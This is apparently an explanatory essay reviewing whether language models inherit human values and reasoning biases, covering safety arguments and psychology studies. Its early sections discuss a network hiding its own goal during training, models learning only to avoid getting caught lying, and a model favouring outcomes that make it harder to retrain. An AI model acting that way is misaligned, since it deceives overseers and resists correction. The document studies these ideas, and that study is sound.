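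Cohen and Hutter also discuss deception, adapting an argument from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Part of the network might have its own goal, help to predict well during training so that training doesn't change it, and pursue that goal later. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's only useful job during training would be to approve the human-like answer every time. That takes no computation, so training would tend to put those weights to better use. They admit that this isn't conclusive, partly because it depends on how developers build the network.

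Their conclusion applies to imitators. They consider reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term a serious extinction risk, and many chatbots have had some reinforcement learning. An imitator could also do harm without causing extinction, since a faithful imitation of a cruel person would be cruel.

### Understanding a value and being moved by it

Before chatbots, MIRI researchers often illustrated the danger of AI with wishes that go wrong. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, someone wishes for his mother to be out of a building, and a genie throws her out. In *The Value Learning Problem* (2016), Soares warned that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, which might not be what people intended. But GPT-4 generally did what people meant. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI should therefore expect alignment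 to be easier than it had thought.

Barnett distinguishes between understanding human values, giving people judgements of outcomes based on them, and caring about them. He thinks GPT-4 understands them and can judge outcomes almost as well as an average person, but he doesn't claim that it cares. Giving people these judgements matters because a system that only understood human values might lie or stay silent about them. If people can consult a system's judgements, they could in principle use them to set another system's goal.

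Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said the hard part is getting something as complicated as human values into the system's preferences, not just its predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he had never claimed that MIRI expected AI not to understand people, and that his point was about specifying values.

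MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, has a good example of understanding a purpose without caring about it. Learning that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction doesn't make people object to contraceptives.

Another commenter explained why training might produce the same gap. False beliefs lead to bad predictions, so training corrects them, but a system with the wrong preferences can predict just as well. Pretraining especially penalises a network for misjudging what an honest person would write, but not for being indifferent to honesty. Someone objected that developers can choose to penalise bad conduct as well as bad predictions. That is right about post-training, but the commenter answered that a system that behaves well for an ulterior reason would score as highly as one that behaves well because it cares.

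Others questioned how useful GPT-4's judgement is. One wrote that a program could also phone a random person and ask what is good, and that this wouldn't solve any part of alignment. Someone replied that a stranger on the phone lacks context, while a language model's judgement can be part of the system that makes the decision. A further comment was that a better picture of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including bad ones. What matters is whether human values become easier to specify than the alternatives.

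Another commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. The question is fair, because the training objective doesn't determine how a network works inside. Anyone who claims that values drive a network's behavior needs evidence, and so does anyone who denies it.

### Why people copy each other

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, compares how people and language models absorb culture in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). Your brain predicts sounds when you listen to someone and sends commands to your mouth when you speak, and there is no simple way to turn those predictions into commands. Byrnes argues that people therefore imitate others only because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire ultimately comes from the brain's innate reward signals. You're more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire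 takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does.

He imagines watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. You learn that Ahmed wants ice cream and that queuing is a way to get it, but this doesn't make you want to queue unless you already like ice cream. Most people would also react to Ahmed himself, perhaps with pity or scorn, because they have social drives that make them care about fitting in. Someone without those drives would learn the same facts and be indifferent to him.

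Byrnes argues that human-like desires "come along for the ride" when a base model imitates human text, even though the model has no innate social drives. The model imitates mechanically, without needing to want to. When it predicts that the next letter is "a", it writes "a". Kindness in a model's output usually isn't the start of a betrayal, because it usually isn't in human text. Byrnes rejects Yudkowsky's argument about prediction. He largely agrees with the inheritance account about how current models behave, but he doesn't expect this to last.

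He attributes about 99% of language models' skilled behaviour to imitation. To illustrate, he guesses that a model has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a difficult proof before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On these numbers, the chance rises by about 49.5 factors of ten in total, and pretraining accounts for 47 of them, or 95%.

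However, this way of counting is a poor measure of values. Much of the improvement from pretraining is in producing coherent text, and both kind and cruel replies are coherent. If post-training raised the share of kind replies from 10% to 99%, it would add only about one factor of ten but greatly change how the model treats people.

### The case for ruthless goals in more capable systems

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), published in February 2026, Byrnes argues that an AI has only two practical ways to do impressive things. It can imitate people who do them, or it can search for actions that achieve its goals, which he calls consequentialism. He considers consequentialism ruthless by default because it selects whatever works. If the goal is for a person to be happy, drugging her may be the surest method. If training penalizes lying, the system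 may learn only to avoid getting caught.

Byrnes argues that superintelligence will be ruthless whether or not it comes from language models. If language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, he expects that they will never go far beyond human text and that developers will reach superintelligence with another kind of AI. If developers do make language models superintelligent, he thinks they will have had to add so much consequentialism that the models become ruthless too.

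*Foom & Doom 2* describes how this could happen to language models. Some of a base model's behaviour is kind and stays kind, some is kind until there is a chance to betray someone, and the rest is grumpy or incoherent. Training on human approval removes most of the grumpy and incoherent behaviour but rewards both kinds of kindness, so their ratio stays roughly as it was in human text. Byrnes expects training on success at tasks to then worsen the ratio, because it favours whatever works. He cites reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more. But he also says that buggy training tasks let models succeed by cheating, and developers can fix those. His proportions are a sketch, so we can't use them to estimate the size of the effect.

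The weakest step is the claim that consequentialism leads to ruthlessness. People pursue goals for decades and invent new sciences, and most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts that evolution gave them. A commenter suggested that a model might pick up something like those instincts by imitation, then keep learning with human-like goals.

Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which someone seals millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make the kind of progress humanity has made, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks that decision has to depend on whether the ideas help to achieve something. Over the centuries, what the models learned from human text would matter less and less.

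Another commenter proposed continuing to train the models' character throughout. Byrnes answered that this works because people who write that they will be honest usually go on to be honest. If everyone who wrote this then lied, the same training would produce liars. The further a model moves from human text, the less reason there is to expect the training to work.

This is a good reason to expect inherited values to weaken, but it doesn't show they would disappear. Success doesn't have to be the only standard for keeping an idea, since people also reject effective methods they consider wrong. A system that starts with decent values might do the same, and those values would then affect what it learns next.

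### Agency outside the character

Yudkowsky's actress and Byrnes's ruthless planner both have goals that don't belong to the character they play. Marks and colleagues leave open whether chatbots have such goals. One extreme view is that the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. The opposite view is that the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals.

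An intermediate possibility is a "router" that chooses between characters. If developers trained a chatbot to keep users engaged, it might learn to change characters whenever a user lost interest. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of the characters cared about it. The network might also simulate a story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt, as in *Breaking Bad*, without ever planning to.

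Goal-directed behaviour doesn't require human characters, because networks have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning without any human examples. Marks and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be different, partly because post-training may mostly bring out abilities the model already has. They cite mixed evidence for this. Language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but small models seemed to acquire new abilities when fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles.

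Text outside conversations also gives some evidence. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a programming notebook file. A base model might do the same, so this is evidence against the idea that the model pursues its own goals everywhere. But when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of instructions for making anthrax, it always changed the subject, even though the text contained no Assistant.

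Pure prediction explains neither this nor the same model's bias in the coin-toss experiment. The network may have acquired preferences of its own that match the Assistant's, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text. Marks and colleagues didn't notice the Assistant character becoming a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, even though post-training grew substantially that year.

### Observations that would tell the two views apart

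When a base model writes a kind reply for a kind character, it may value kindness or may only be predicting what the character would say. Behaviour alone can't establish what a system values, but the most useful tests are those where predicting accurately would produce different text from acting on a human value.

Researchers could check whether a base model's predictions lean towards a value more than its training text does. Suppose people in stories with a certain opening return a lost wallet 40% of the time. A pure predictor would give this outcome a 40% probability. A network that had acquired honesty as a value might give it 60%, and would lean the same way whether the finder was a saint or a thief. The coin toss tested for this kind of lean, and the base model showed none. A similar result in stories where characters make real choices would be stronger evidence for the prediction view.

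Researchers could test Byrnes's forecast by giving copies of one base model the same character training, then different amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks that can't reward cheating. They could then measure how the copies treat people when that treatment doesn't affect the task. If Byrnes is right, more of this training would probably make the copies less considerate. Under the persona account, it should change them little, as long as a decent person could have given the rewarded answers.

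If a model had aims separate from those of the characters it writes, unrelated characters would share an aim that they had no reason of their own to hold. For example, the model might favour outcomes that make it harder to retrain whether it was writing a villain, a helpful assistant or a computer file. If this stopped when researchers suppressed the internal features associated with the Assistant, the more likely explanation would be that the Assistant's preferences were affecting other text.

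## The view that models err like people because they face the same problem

Both views so far assume that a base model's human-like errors came from the people who wrote its training text. Lampinen and colleagues point out that, for the errors they studied, people and models may instead have each found the same shortcut because it works. Most of what people and models come across is believable, so relying on believability helps people draw correct conclusions and helps models predict text. If that is the explanation, a shared error is evidence of similar experience and limits, and it gives no reason to think that text passes on habits of mind.

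### Biases as a good use of limited resources

Psychologists usually identify a bias by comparing people's answers with those of logic or probability theory, which ignore how much effort an answer takes. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, count the effort too. On their account, the best strategy for a given situation is

h* = argmax { E[u(result)] − E[cost] }

Here h ranges over the strategies a brain can carry out, u(result) is how good the resulting decision is, and the cost is the time and attention the person could have spent on something else. People don't solve this equation for each decision. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution and learning have mostly solved it for them, often by supplying a simple rule of thumb. For example, someone who wants to win at least $5 may go through seven gambles in order and stop at the second, because all its payoffs are above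 $5. One of the remaining five may be better, but checking them would take more time and attention.

Some biases also follow from thinking about only a few cases. People tend to avoid extreme probabilities, which *The Bayesian Sampler* explains as sensible inference from a small mental sample. Suppose you judge how often a train is late by recalling five journeys, none of them late. Five is too few to justify answering 0%. If you started with no idea of the rate, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of 1 in 7, or about 14%.

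Researchers guess what operations the mind can perform and how much time and effort they take, work out the best strategy, compare it with what people do, and revise the guesses if the two don't match. With enough revision, this method could make almost any bias look sensible. Some results also go against the theory. In simple perceptual tasks, people gather more evidence before deciding than would earn them the most reward. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how closely people approach the ideal.

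### Belief bias without a biased teacher

The same reasoning can produce the errors that Lampinen and colleagues studied. Imagine a reasoner who has to say whether arguments are valid, but can only check them roughly. Her check gives these results (all the numbers in this example are invented):

| Result of the check | Valid arguments | Invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Looks sound | 60% | 10% |
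| Unclear | 30% | 30% |
| Looks flawed | 10% | 60% |

She has also learned from experience that three quarters of arguments with believable conclusions are valid, compared with one quarter of those with unbelievable conclusions. The rates differ because valid reasoning from true premises always leads to a true conclusion, while bad reasoning often leads to a false one.

For a believable conclusion, she therefore starts with odds of 3:1 that the argument is valid. An unclear check leaves the odds unchanged, and finding an apparent flaw divides them by six, to 1:2, so she accepts the argument unless it looks flawed. For an unbelievable conclusion, she starts at 1:3 and accepts the argument only if it looks sound, which raises the odds to 2:1. As a result, she accepts 40% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10% of those with unbelievable ones.

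With this policy, she judges 82.5% of everyday arguments correctly. She would get only 75% right if she ignored the conclusion and tossed a coin whenever the check was unclear. When a psychologist tests her with equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments of each kind, believability no longer indicates validity. Her accuracy drops to 75%, and her mistakes form the pattern known as belief bias.

A network could learn the same error-prone policy as people even from text written by perfect logicians, as long as its own way of checking answers stayed rough. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) gives a reason to expect this. A network with limited capacity has to use it on the situations it meets most often, so it does worse on unusual ones. The paper describes similar learning in people, who learned to ignore base rates after repeated practice on problems where those rates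 carried little information, and then made mistakes when the rates mattered.

The example also predicts that the bias will shrink as the check improves, since a perfect check would make believability irrelevant. Lampinen and colleagues found that having large models write out their reasoning sometimes reduced the bias. But copying would produce the same result, because people who write out their steps probably make fewer mistakes, and a model continuing such text should also make fewer.

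*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with 42 open models on everyday reasoning questions and found that both tended to find the same questions hard. People's accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher where a model's margin between the answers was one standard deviation larger, and adjusting for how common the wording was barely changed this. The correlation doesn't show whether models share a shortcut with people or copied their mistakes, because either would produce it.

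Even a complete explanation of why people have a bias might not explain why models have it. In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) consider cognitive biases inherent to human thinking and unlikely to be learned through exposure, but argue that they leave traces throughout the statistics of language, where models pick them up. For instance, people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate, and that preference affects what they write. The same bias could therefore come from limited resources in people and from copying in models.

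### Errors derived from the training objective

Models don't share all of our limits. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, lists three that shape human thought: a person has one lifetime to learn in, one brain to think with, and no way to copy its contents into another. GPT-3 learned from more than 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths compares to over 5,000 years of continuous speech. He expects AI systems without these limits to have a different kind of intelligence. If he is right, models should err like people only where they face a similar problem, and their other errors should look unfamiliar.

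McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, looked for the unfamiliar ones. Autoregression is the technical name for predicting each token from those before it. Most researchers test models with tasks designed for people, which may miss mistakes that people don't make. McCoy and colleagues, who include Griffiths, instead asked what errors a text predictor ought to make, then chose tasks that would bring them out. They started from Bayes' rule:

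P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

When a task has only one correct answer, such as decoding a message, the first factor should determine the answer. But if the network's estimate of that factor is noisy, several answers remain possible, and the second factor favours the one that is the most likely text. In the same way, the reasoner in the last example favoured believable conclusions.

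In one test, GPT-4 had to decode a sentence saying that some names "were chanted for security reasons", and it wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose its reading of the code favoured "chanted" by 10 to 1, but "changed" was 1,000 times as likely in that sentence. Together, these odds favour "changed" by 100 to 1.

McCoy and colleagues made three predictions. Models should do better when the correct answer is likely text, when the task is common online and, less reliably, when the input is likely text. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 on eleven tasks, including counting words, forming acronyms, sorting lists and multiplying numbers. To vary the probability of a sentence, they took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and shuffled the result to make the least likely version. GPT-4's accuracy varied widely:

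| Task for GPT-4 | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list of words | Likely answer: 97% | Unlikely answer: 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Likely answer: 83% | Unlikely answer: 2% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common variant: 42% | Rare variant: 23% |
| Encode a sentence by shifting letters 13 places | Likely input: 21% | Unlikely input: 11% |
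| Decode a message with shifted letters | Shifts of 1, 3 and 13: at least 50% | Every other shift: under 3% |

The last task uses a cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 12 is no more complicated than a shift of 13, but it is over 100 times rarer online, where people use 13 to hide spoilers. When GPT-4 couldn't decode a message, it sometimes produced a famous quotation instead, as when it decoded a sentence about a university professor as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Models also tended to count lists more accurately when the length was a multiple of ten, since people write those numbers more often.

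There were exceptions, since Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well and Gemini 1.0 couldn't decode any. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its accuracy on the ciphers, but the pattern remained. All five models were chatbots, so post-training could have contributed to the pattern, but McCoy and colleagues focus on pretraining because it makes up most of the training.

People rarely decode a message about a professor and get a line from Hamlet, so models are unlikely to have copied this mistake from human text. The results are good evidence that a training objective can create errors by itself, but weaker evidence that models and people make the same errors because they face the same problem. McCoy and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people, and they suspect that people would be less affected by how likely the text is.

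### Whether the effect has lasted

The same group repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model's accuracy at decoding shifted letters still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

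The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed, but it came back when the tasks got harder. When every word in a list started with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or second letters of words, but used far more tokens for the second letters. Reinforcement learning seems to have hidden much of the effect without removing it.

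It is unclear how much of this survives in the models of 2025 and 2026. A newer model that gets every task right would show no gap in accuracy even if it still had the underlying tendency, so a fair retest would need harder tasks or a count of reasoning tokens. Running code also helps models get the right answer, because a short program can shift letters by 12 places as easily as by 13.

Models still have a related weakness. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) asked seven models which of two letters appeared more often in a sequence. When the models answered directly, they mostly did no better than an uninformed guess. The last few letters had far too much influence on their answers, the first few had slightly too much, and those in between had little. When the models reasoned first, every position counted almost equally and their answers improved. The task is too simple for human opinions about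 it to matter much, so the models probably didn't copy these errors from people.

### Errors that come from a network's design

This result resembles people's tendency to give extra weight to the beginning and end of a list, but a network's design can also produce order effects. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys research on models' mistakes and traces models' cognitive biases to three sources: human error in the pretraining text, post-training on biased human judgements, and the design of the network. Its main example of the third is causal masking.

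In a network with causal masking, the computation at each token can use only that token and earlier ones. In a list of ten one-token items, the first item can affect the computation at all ten positions, and the last only at its own. This gives early items an advantage that Song and colleagues describe as independent of the data. It could contribute to anchoring, where the first number someone hears pulls their later estimates towards it.

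Masking doesn't fully explain the letter-counting result, since the last letters had the most influence. A predictor might learn to favour recent tokens because the next word usually depends most on the last few. Either way, an order effect is poor evidence of copying. Researchers could separate these causes by training networks with different masking on the same text, then training one design on texts with different patterns.

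Old information can interfere with recall of newer updates, as when someone remembers a friend's old phone number instead of the new one. Song and colleagues report that this interference is much stronger in models than in people. If models had simply copied it from people, there would be no obvious reason for it to be so much stronger in models.

### Conventions and myths

Some human patterns are too arbitrary for a shared problem to explain. GPT-4 decoded text enciphered with a shift of 3 letters at least half the time, but with a shift of 4 less than 3% of the time. Later writers used 3 because Julius Caesar did, not because anything about the alphabet makes it special. Similarly, a learner with limited resources but accurate information about brains would have no reason to conclude that people use only 10% of theirs.

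These examples show that models absorb human conventions and false beliefs, but a false belief is different from a disposition to reason in a certain way. To show that a model inherited such a disposition, we would need to find a habit that is as arbitrary as the myth and affects the model's answers to new questions.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, come closer. In four studies of economic biases, they gave ChatGPT-4o and Qwen reports of behaviour that clearly gave no evidence of people's preferences. An example would be shoppers who all bought one brand because the other had sold out. The models still treated the behaviour as a sign of preference. Yechiam and Tarabeih also consider direct mimicry of behaviour that a report explicitly describes as biased, and warn that scientific papers about biases could become self-fulfilling for language models.

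If that is right, a model could acquire a bias from a psychology paper that warns against it. But the reports were in the prompt, so the studies show only that these models follow descriptions of human behaviour. They don't show that the models' existing biases came from such descriptions during pretraining. Both models had also gone through post-training.

### Models trained on synthetic data

The accounts make different predictions about a model that never sees human writing. If biases come from copying, they should disappear when the training data contains no human mistakes. If they come from a shared problem, they should reappear whenever a limited learner encounters the same patterns people do, and shrink as it becomes more capable. If they come from the network's design, they should change with the design but persist across different training data.

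In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) tried this with a small network of about 10 million weights. They trained it from scratch on a million computer-generated equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50, the calculation that gives a gamble's average payoff. The training data contained no sentences and no human decisions. In the main version, the numbers occurred about as often as they do in everyday life. The frequencies of probabilities came from English phrases such as "likely", and those of amounts came from payments out of UK bank accounts.

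The researchers then froze the network, gave it gambles in the form of equations, and recorded its internal activity. They fitted a statistical formula that used this activity to predict how often people chose each gamble. On a dataset of about 13,000 choice problems, the results were:

| What the predictions used | Variation in human choices explained |
|---|---|
| Network trained with everyday number frequencies | 70.8% |
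| Network trained with all numbers equally common | 69.3% |
| Everyday frequencies, but with the answers removed and signs scrambled | 61.4% |
| Untrained network | 21.0% |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% |
| Average payoffs alone | 31.6% |

Prospect theory, the leading psychological theory of risky choice, holds that people feel losses more than equal gains and give small probabilities too much weight. The network's internal representation of numbers had similar distortions. On the curve that best fitted its representation of probabilities, a 1% chance counts as about 6%, compared with between 5% and 6% on the usual curve for people's choices about gains. Its loss aversion was weaker, with losses counting 1.4 times as much as gains, compared with about 2.25 times for people.

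This is the best evidence here that a human-like bias can arise without biased text, but it has limits. The network never chose a gamble itself, and Zhu and colleagues fitted the final step to human choices, so some of the human pattern came from that fitting. An untrained network given the same fitting explained only 21%, so training mattered a great deal. Yet the network trained without answers still reached 61.4%, so much of the improvement on this dataset came from seeing the numbers rather than from learning to calculate. On a smaller set of gambles, removing the answers had a much larger effect, cutting the figure from 65.5% to 33.8%.

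The data still partly reflected human behaviour, because human language and spending determined how often each number appeared. Making all numbers equally common barely affected the predictions but made the network's distortions less human-like. This fits the idea that the distortions come from experience of the same world, though that world includes other people's behaviour.

LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, a large model trained on human text, did no better on the main dataset. Its internal activity explained 66.2% of the variation when it read the gambles in words, and its stated choices explained only 14.2%. People's preferences among gambles therefore look like a poor test of whether a model has copied people, since a network can learn much of the pattern from arithmetic.

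Belief bias needs a similar experiment with language. Researchers could write a program that generates only valid arguments about everyday subjects, with believable conclusions as common as they are in real life. If networks trained only on that text still accepted invalid arguments for believable conclusions, they couldn't have learned the bias by copying people's mistakes. If the bias appeared only after the researchers added people's mistaken arguments, copying would be the better explanation.

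## Which human reasoning errors language models reproduce

We need to know that people and models share an error before asking where it comes from. Researchers often give a model a famous problem from psychology and compare its answer with how people answered decades ago. Lampinen and colleagues instead wrote new problems and gave the same ones to people and models, which allows a much closer comparison.

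### The same new problems for people and models

The researchers studied content effects, the tendency of people to reason better when the logical answer agrees with what they already believe. The classic problems are all over the web, often with their solutions, so a model may have memorised them. The researchers therefore used three tasks that kept the classic designs but had new subject matter.

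The easiest task was to complete a comparison. If puddles are bigger than seas, then seas must be smaller than puddles, even though both claims are false. The believable version starts from the premise that seas are bigger than puddles.

In the syllogism task, people and models judged whether a conclusion follows from two premises. For example, "all diamonds are gems" and "some gems are transparent" don't prove that some diamonds are transparent, because the transparent gems might all be other stones. The task had twelve sets of four arguments, one for each combination of valid or invalid logic and believable or unbelievable conclusion. All four arguments in a set were about the same three things, such as reptiles, animals and flowers, so the topic couldn't explain differences in how they were judged.

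The hardest task was the Wason selection task, which dates from the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The two cards you must turn over to check the rule are D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it. Most people choose D and 3, although nothing behind the 3 could break the rule. People do much better when the rule is familiar, such as that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The new realistic rules included one that skydivers must have a parachute, while one of the arbitrary rules was that a card with a type of plant must have the name of a philosopher.

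The researchers recruited 985 people online in the United Kingdom and gave each of them at most one problem per task, so that nobody could improve with practice. They tested five main models. Chinchilla and two sizes of PaLM 2 were base models, while Flan-PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-3.5 had also learned to follow instructions. The researchers measured the probability of each possible answer instead of letting the models write freely. For the syllogisms and the cards, they picked the answer whose probability rose the most when the question was present, so that an answer wouldn't be chosen only because its wording is common.

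On the comparisons, people and models were nearly always right, and believability made no measurable difference to their accuracy. On the syllogisms, people and all five models did better when logic and belief agreed. They also shared the same main error, which was accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion was believable. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 model judged arguments almost entirely by believability, while people and the other models were better at spotting invalid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable.

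Models also tended to do better on the individual problems that people found easier. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), the study's preprint, reports that if people solved one syllogism 10 percentage points more often than another of the same type, models solved it about 5 points more often. For the comparisons, the figure was about 2.5 points.

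Models were also less confident on problems that took people longer. Confidence here means the gap between the log-probabilities of a model's top two answers. The link held after controlling for the type of problem and whether the model was right. It was clear for the comparisons, only just statistically significant for the syllogisms, and absent for the card problems.

Chinchilla was much more accurate and less biased when it chose the right conclusion from a list than when it judged a single argument. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people also showed less bias when they chose between a valid and an invalid argument.

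These similarities are more detailed than a shared average score, but either copying or a shared shortcut could produce them. Lampinen and colleagues leave both possibilities open and add that people may also pick up some of their reasoning habits by imitating each other. To distinguish between these explanations, they suggest changing the training data and seeing which changes make the bias appear.

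### Different mistakes on the card task

Someone who picks two of the four cards at random will be right one time in six. Overall, people did not do significantly better than that, even when the researchers offered some of them a 50 pence bonus for a correct answer. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on the realistic rules but not on the arbitrary ones. The large models generally did better than people. All five did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, although the advantage was only borderline for two.

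Models and people also gave different wrong answers. People tended to pick the two cards that the rule mentions, like D and 3, or two cards about the same half of the rule, like D and F. Models made both mistakes less often, but were more likely to pick a card that the rule doesn't apply to, such as F, along with one of the numbers. Models and people also differed in which individual card problems were hard for them.

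Models also differed from people on rules that combined familiar parts in senseless ways, such as a rule that doctors must have a parachute. Models did well above chance on these, while people did poorly. When a rule contradicted expectations, such as one that skydivers must have a wetsuit, models did little better than chance and people again did poorly.

A task with five possible wrong answers is a good test of whether models copy human errors, because a model that does should choose the same wrong answers as people. But the models' choices depended on the scoring method. When the researchers took the most probable answer, the larger PaLM 2 model got more than 75% right with every type of rule, while some other models did worse. In some cases, the models' mistakes also became more like people's. Every model that beat chance did better with realistic rules under both scoring methods, so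 that finding is more reliable than the difference in errors.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences between people and models. People clicked one card at a time and could change their minds, while a model had to give both cards at once. A model may also misunderstand the prompt. And models learn about skydiving or drinking laws only from text, without direct experience.

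### GPT-3 and the textbook problems

An earlier study shows why new problems matter. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 twelve short problems, most of them well known in psychology. It answered six correctly and made a typical human mistake on the other six.

In Binz and Schulz's 2022 preprint, GPT-3 made several reasoning errors that are common in people. One problem describes Linda, who is outspoken, bright and politically active. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-3 made the same mistake, known as the conjunction fallacy. It also gave the tempting wrong answers to the bat-and-ball puzzle and two similar ones. When asked whether a small or a large hospital has more days on which over 60% of newborns are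 boys, GPT-3 gave people's usual answer, that the two are about equal. The small hospital has more such days, because small samples vary more.

Some of these problems were probably in GPT-3's training data, so its twelve human-like answers out of twelve are weaker evidence than they may seem. Binz and Schulz raised this worry themselves, and Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023) repeated it in a reply, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models needs to extend beyond human biases*.

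GPT-3 stopped answering like a person when Binz and Schulz made small changes to the problems. One problem concerns a taxi accident in a city where 15% of the taxis are blue and 85% are green. Asked for the probability that the taxi was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. When the bat-and-ball problem was changed to say that the bat costs a dollar more than the bat, it still put the price of the ball at 10 cents. It solved a version of the card task that most people get wrong, then failed when the same cards came in a different order.

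GPT-3 may well have copied "10 cents" from people. But if it had only learned that these words tend to follow a question about a bat and a ball, it had not learned the habit of reasoning that leads people to that answer.

Binz and Schulz also looked for six biases in choices between gambles and found three. GPT-3 tended to choose sure outcomes, changed its choice when the same outcomes were presented as losses instead of gains, and gave more weight to the difference between 1% and 2% than to that between 41% and 42%. Unlike people, it did not give more weight to the difference between $10 and $20 than to that between $110 and $120. Binz and Schulz identify the model only as "Davinci", a name that OpenAI used for both base and post-trained versions of GPT-3, so these results are weak evidence about base models.

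### Popular falsehoods and larger models

Some widespread errors are false beliefs rather than faulty inferences. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions for *TruthfulQA* that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. They call a model's false answer an "imitative falsehood" if the answer is likely in its training text. When they asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version's full answer was "You smash a mirror," and the largest version's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck.

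TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common human misconceptions. The largest GPT-3 had the best result, 58%, far below the 94% that a person scored. That person could look things up online, so the 94% doesn't show how often people hold these misconceptions. Larger models generally did worse, and the largest in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

That is to be expected if models copy falsehoods from text and larger models copy better, but the researchers also designed the test to be hard for the largest GPT-3. They removed questions that it consistently answered correctly, which left 437, then used what they had learned to write another 380. To check whether the wording explained the result, they also gave the models questions of the same form that involved no misconception. Larger models did better than smaller ones on those questions.

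The scoring may have helped the smaller models, because an answer such as "no comment" counts as truthful. Larger models gave more informative answers, so they had more chances to say something false. But they also did worse than smaller models in a multiple-choice version, where a model couldn't gain by being vague.

These scores are for models from 2021. Lin and colleagues report that by the time they finished the paper, several newer systems did better, though still much worse than the person. These included InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. The decline with size appeared in models that mostly imitated text, so we can't infer from it how often a current chatbot repeats a myth.

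### Thirty biases in twenty models

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues later tested many more biases at once in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. They tested 20 models available in 2024, from companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta. They wrote a pair of templates for each of 30 biases, and GPT-4o filled in the details for 200 situations a manager might face. Five variations for each bias in each situation gave 30,000 tests.

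Each test asks for the same decision twice, with one difference that should affect only a biased decision-maker. To test for anchoring, for example, one version asks what percentage of a budget to spend on a purpose. The other asks whether to spend more than 87%, then asks for the percentage. If a₁ and a₂ are the options that the model chose, the score in most tests is

m = k(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

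Here k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. A model that chose option 6 in one version and option 4 in the other would score 0.33 or −0.33, depending on the direction. A weakness of the formula is that a shift from 2 to 1 scores 0.5, but a shift from 7 to 6 scores 0.14.

Malberg and colleagues found every bias in at least some models. The averages varied widely:

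| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Information bias | Seek information that won't help | 0.54 |
| Framing effect | Choose differently when the wording changes | 0.41 |
| Anchoring | Stay close to a number they have just seen | 0.39 |
| Loss aversion | Mind losses more than equal gains | 0.33 |
| Planning fallacy | Underestimate how long a task will take | −0.02 |
| Endowment effect | Value things more because they own them | −0.05 |
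| Status-quo bias | Prefer to leave things as they are | −0.42 |
| Disposition effect | Sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost | −0.69 |

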